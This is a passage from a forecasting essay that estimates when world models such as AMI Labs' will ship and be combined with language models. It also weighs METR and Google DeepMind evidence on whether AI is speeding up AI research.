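*Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, published in August 2026 by FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting tools, lists several accounts that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has given of its timing. LeCun has indicated that AMI may not have a product for about five years. At AMI's launch, he told *Wired* that the first models would come out "quickly". In July 2026, he told the BBC that AMI would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial applications in 2027.

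These statements can all be true if LeCun means different things by a model, an application and a product. But in September Michael Rabbat, a co-founder of AMI, said the company was still doing research and planned no announcements about products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface is May 2028, with an 80 percent interval from March 2027 to January 2031. The interval starts that early because AMI may release open models alongside its papers, as LeCun's old laboratory at Meta did. It extends to 2031 because AMI may instead behave like Safe Superintelligence, a start-up of roughly 50 people that, according to FutureSearch, has shipped nothing in more than two years.

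A public release could also come well after the first real use, since a private system in a factory or hospital would not count. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports LeCun's view that the near-term uses are industrial, such as controlling factories and engines, and AMI has an exclusive healthcare partnership with Nabla.

The other forecast is a 15 percent chance that an AMI world model beats frontier language models on a widely recognized or independently verified benchmark before 2028. AMI itself has to release the model and make the comparison, so a win by Google DeepMind or Xing's team would not count. Most of the 15 percent comes from areas where language models are weak, such as planning from video.

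The release-date forecast provides a check on the 15 percent forecast that AMI will win. Its interval implies a 10 percent chance of a release before March 2027, and its median implies 50 percent by May 2028. Spreading the difference evenly over the months between gives about 37 percent by the end of 2027. AMI can't win without a release, so a 15 percent chance of winning overall implies about a 40 percent chance if it releases in time. That seems high for a first release from a company whose chief executive calls world models complementary to language models. If the chance of winning after a timely release were 20 percent, the overall forecast would fall to about 7 percent.

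Both numbers are based on the judgment of one forecaster, who admits that their own belief in language models may be the main reason AMI ranks low among similar start-ups. FutureSearch has a good record on other subjects, and was first in a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters when it described its methods. But tournament questions usually resolve within months, so doing well on them is weak evidence of skill at predicting a laboratory's release two years ahead.

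The AMI forecast is also about whether a world model will outperform language models. If one does, it would show that world models can do something language models can't, which is a reason to combine them. But someone could build an agent that combines both even if AMI never publishes a result.

Expert surveys have mostly covered what AI will be able to do, and seldom how it will work inside. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in Asterisk, re-examines one survey in which experts gave the years when they thought AI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching each milestone on a list. The median answer for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes was mid-2020, and the article dates the achievement to 2021. According to the article, deciding when AI first achieved something is hard and subjective, even for tasks that anyone can watch. An architecture is harder to date than a task,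 which is a good reason to tie each forecasting question to a published number.

### Is AI already shortening the lags?

The historical rate comes from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI now speeds up that work, a combination that used to take four years might take two. The best evidence on whether it does comes from two companies, and the reports on them seem to disagree.

METR, an outside evaluator, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was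 not the cause.

The central measurement, an index of benchmark scores, rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also cannot verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

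A heading in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". However, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the company's internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range. Google could not distinguish it statistically from no change, which is unsurprising after about six months, and the index would probably have missed a moderate acceleration.

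So the reports are consistent with a real speed-up at both companies, with a larger one at Anthropic. They are also consistent with no speed-up at Google, which says Argon, its model furthest above the trend, owed its lead to more money and computing. AI writes more than 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still need a person's edits. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin nonetheless says the company is starting to reach recursive self-improvement, in which models help build their successors.

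Employees' estimates of their own speed are a poor guide to a company's progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, six times METR's estimate for the company. One reason, given by METR (2026) in a May survey of AI users, is that people take on extra tasks that are worth doing only because AI does them quickly.

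Some researchers expect the acceleration to continue. The article about Google's index reports that specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, interviewed for a Gladstone AI report, expect full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. METR saw no important bottleneck for the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding. Lower forecasts have recently been wrong, including Ryan Greenblatt's prediction of a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

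These forecasts concern research in general, and combining language models with world models may need more than quick execution. In an October 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI, AI models failed to match a new training method. Models that succeed at well-specified tasks would help a team tune ECHO's loss weight, for instance, but might not help it invent a better loss.

Only part of the lag consists of research, too. Suppose that half of the time from demonstration to routine use goes into research and the other half into collecting data, testing with customers and waiting for cheaper computation. If AI doubles the speed of the first half only, the whole process becomes

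1 / (0.5/2 + 0.5) = 1.33 times as fast.

The constant-rate estimates for the end of 2028 then rise from 9 and 17 percent to 12 and 22 percent. If AI doubled the speed of everything, they would rise to 17 and 31 percent.

Faster research could even make the combination unnecessary, just as better conventional networks removed the need for neural module networks. If ordinary training makes language models much better at predicting what a command will do, companies will have less reason to add a learned world model.

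### Money, data and the price of looking ahead

World model companies are well funded. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and Odyssey raised $310 million in June. The chip company AMD plans to buy World Labs, a start-up founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for $8.2 billion. General Intuition, which trains models on video games, has raised more than $650 million in a year, according to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*. None of the nine earlier combinations had start-ups with this much funding at a comparable stage.

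Funding pays for recordings and computation, but it can also delay a release. FutureSearch estimates that AMI could fund a team of 30 to 50 people for years, and Cadena 3 observes that well-funded companies in the field feel little pressure to settle on one project. Funding is therefore a better reason to expect early research results than early products.

Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition said at the Slush conference in Helsinki in November 2026 that a lack of training data slows robotics more than anything else. The scarcest data are recordings of actions together with their results. General Intuition uses video games as a source because every keystroke has a visible effect. Its MIRA model learned from 10,000 hours of Rocket League and simulates a four-player match at 20 frames per second. Game recordings are cheap and plentiful, since players upload billions of clips a year to Medal,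 the platform that the company uses. But pressing a key involves no grip or weight, and robots have most trouble with contact between objects. In the near future, Mitchell expects thousands of kinds of robot that each do a narrowly defined job, which would not require connecting a general language model to a world model.

Each simulation also takes time and computation. An agent that compares eight actions by simulating each one three steps ahead needs 24 predictions before each real step. In a terminal, running a harmless command usually takes less time than having a language model write out its probable result, so simulating an action first is worthwhile only if the action is slow, expensive or irreversible. Robots can benefit more from simulating their actions first, but they have less time to do it.

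Joint training will probably become standard before optional simulators do, at least in text environments, because it adds almost no computation at run time. Inaccurate predictions are also less of a problem for it, since the agent acts on real replies from the environment.

### Estimates for the four questions

The ablation in a leading agent requires three things by the end of 2027. A leading laboratory has to make prediction part of its main agent, prediction has to add at least five points to a model that is already strong, and the company has to publish the comparison. Chances of 50, 25 and 30 percent seem reasonable, which multiply to about 4 percent. The second figure is low because ECHO helped so little after demonstrations, and the third because companies rarely publish ablations. Under the wider definition of a leading laboratory, the chance of publication might be 70 percent, since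 Alibaba describes its training in detail, and this would raise the estimate to about 9 percent.

A reasonable estimate for the chance of default use by the end of 2028 is about 20 percent, near the top of the range suggested by the historical cases. It is near the top because the loss is easy to add, research is probably moving faster than it did, and Hassabis has said that Google intends to combine these abilities in one model. It is not higher because developers may keep their training methods secret. The chance that some leading model will have been trained with this loss by then, whether or not its developer says so, could easily be twice as large.

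The swapped-forecast experiment needs no company's permission and only modest computing, so a chance of about 40 percent seems fair. The main doubt is whether anyone will run it on enough decisions and find that false forecasts lower success. Many agents ignore their simulators, so a careful study might well show that the forecasts made little difference.

The chance of meeting the milestone for robots that follow changed instructions is, at a rough guess, 30 percent. Success could plausibly rise from under 25 to 50 percent in a year if developers put several tasks in each training scene, so that the robot has to attend to the words. But this change might help the version without prediction just as much, and then the required ten-point gap between the two would not appear.
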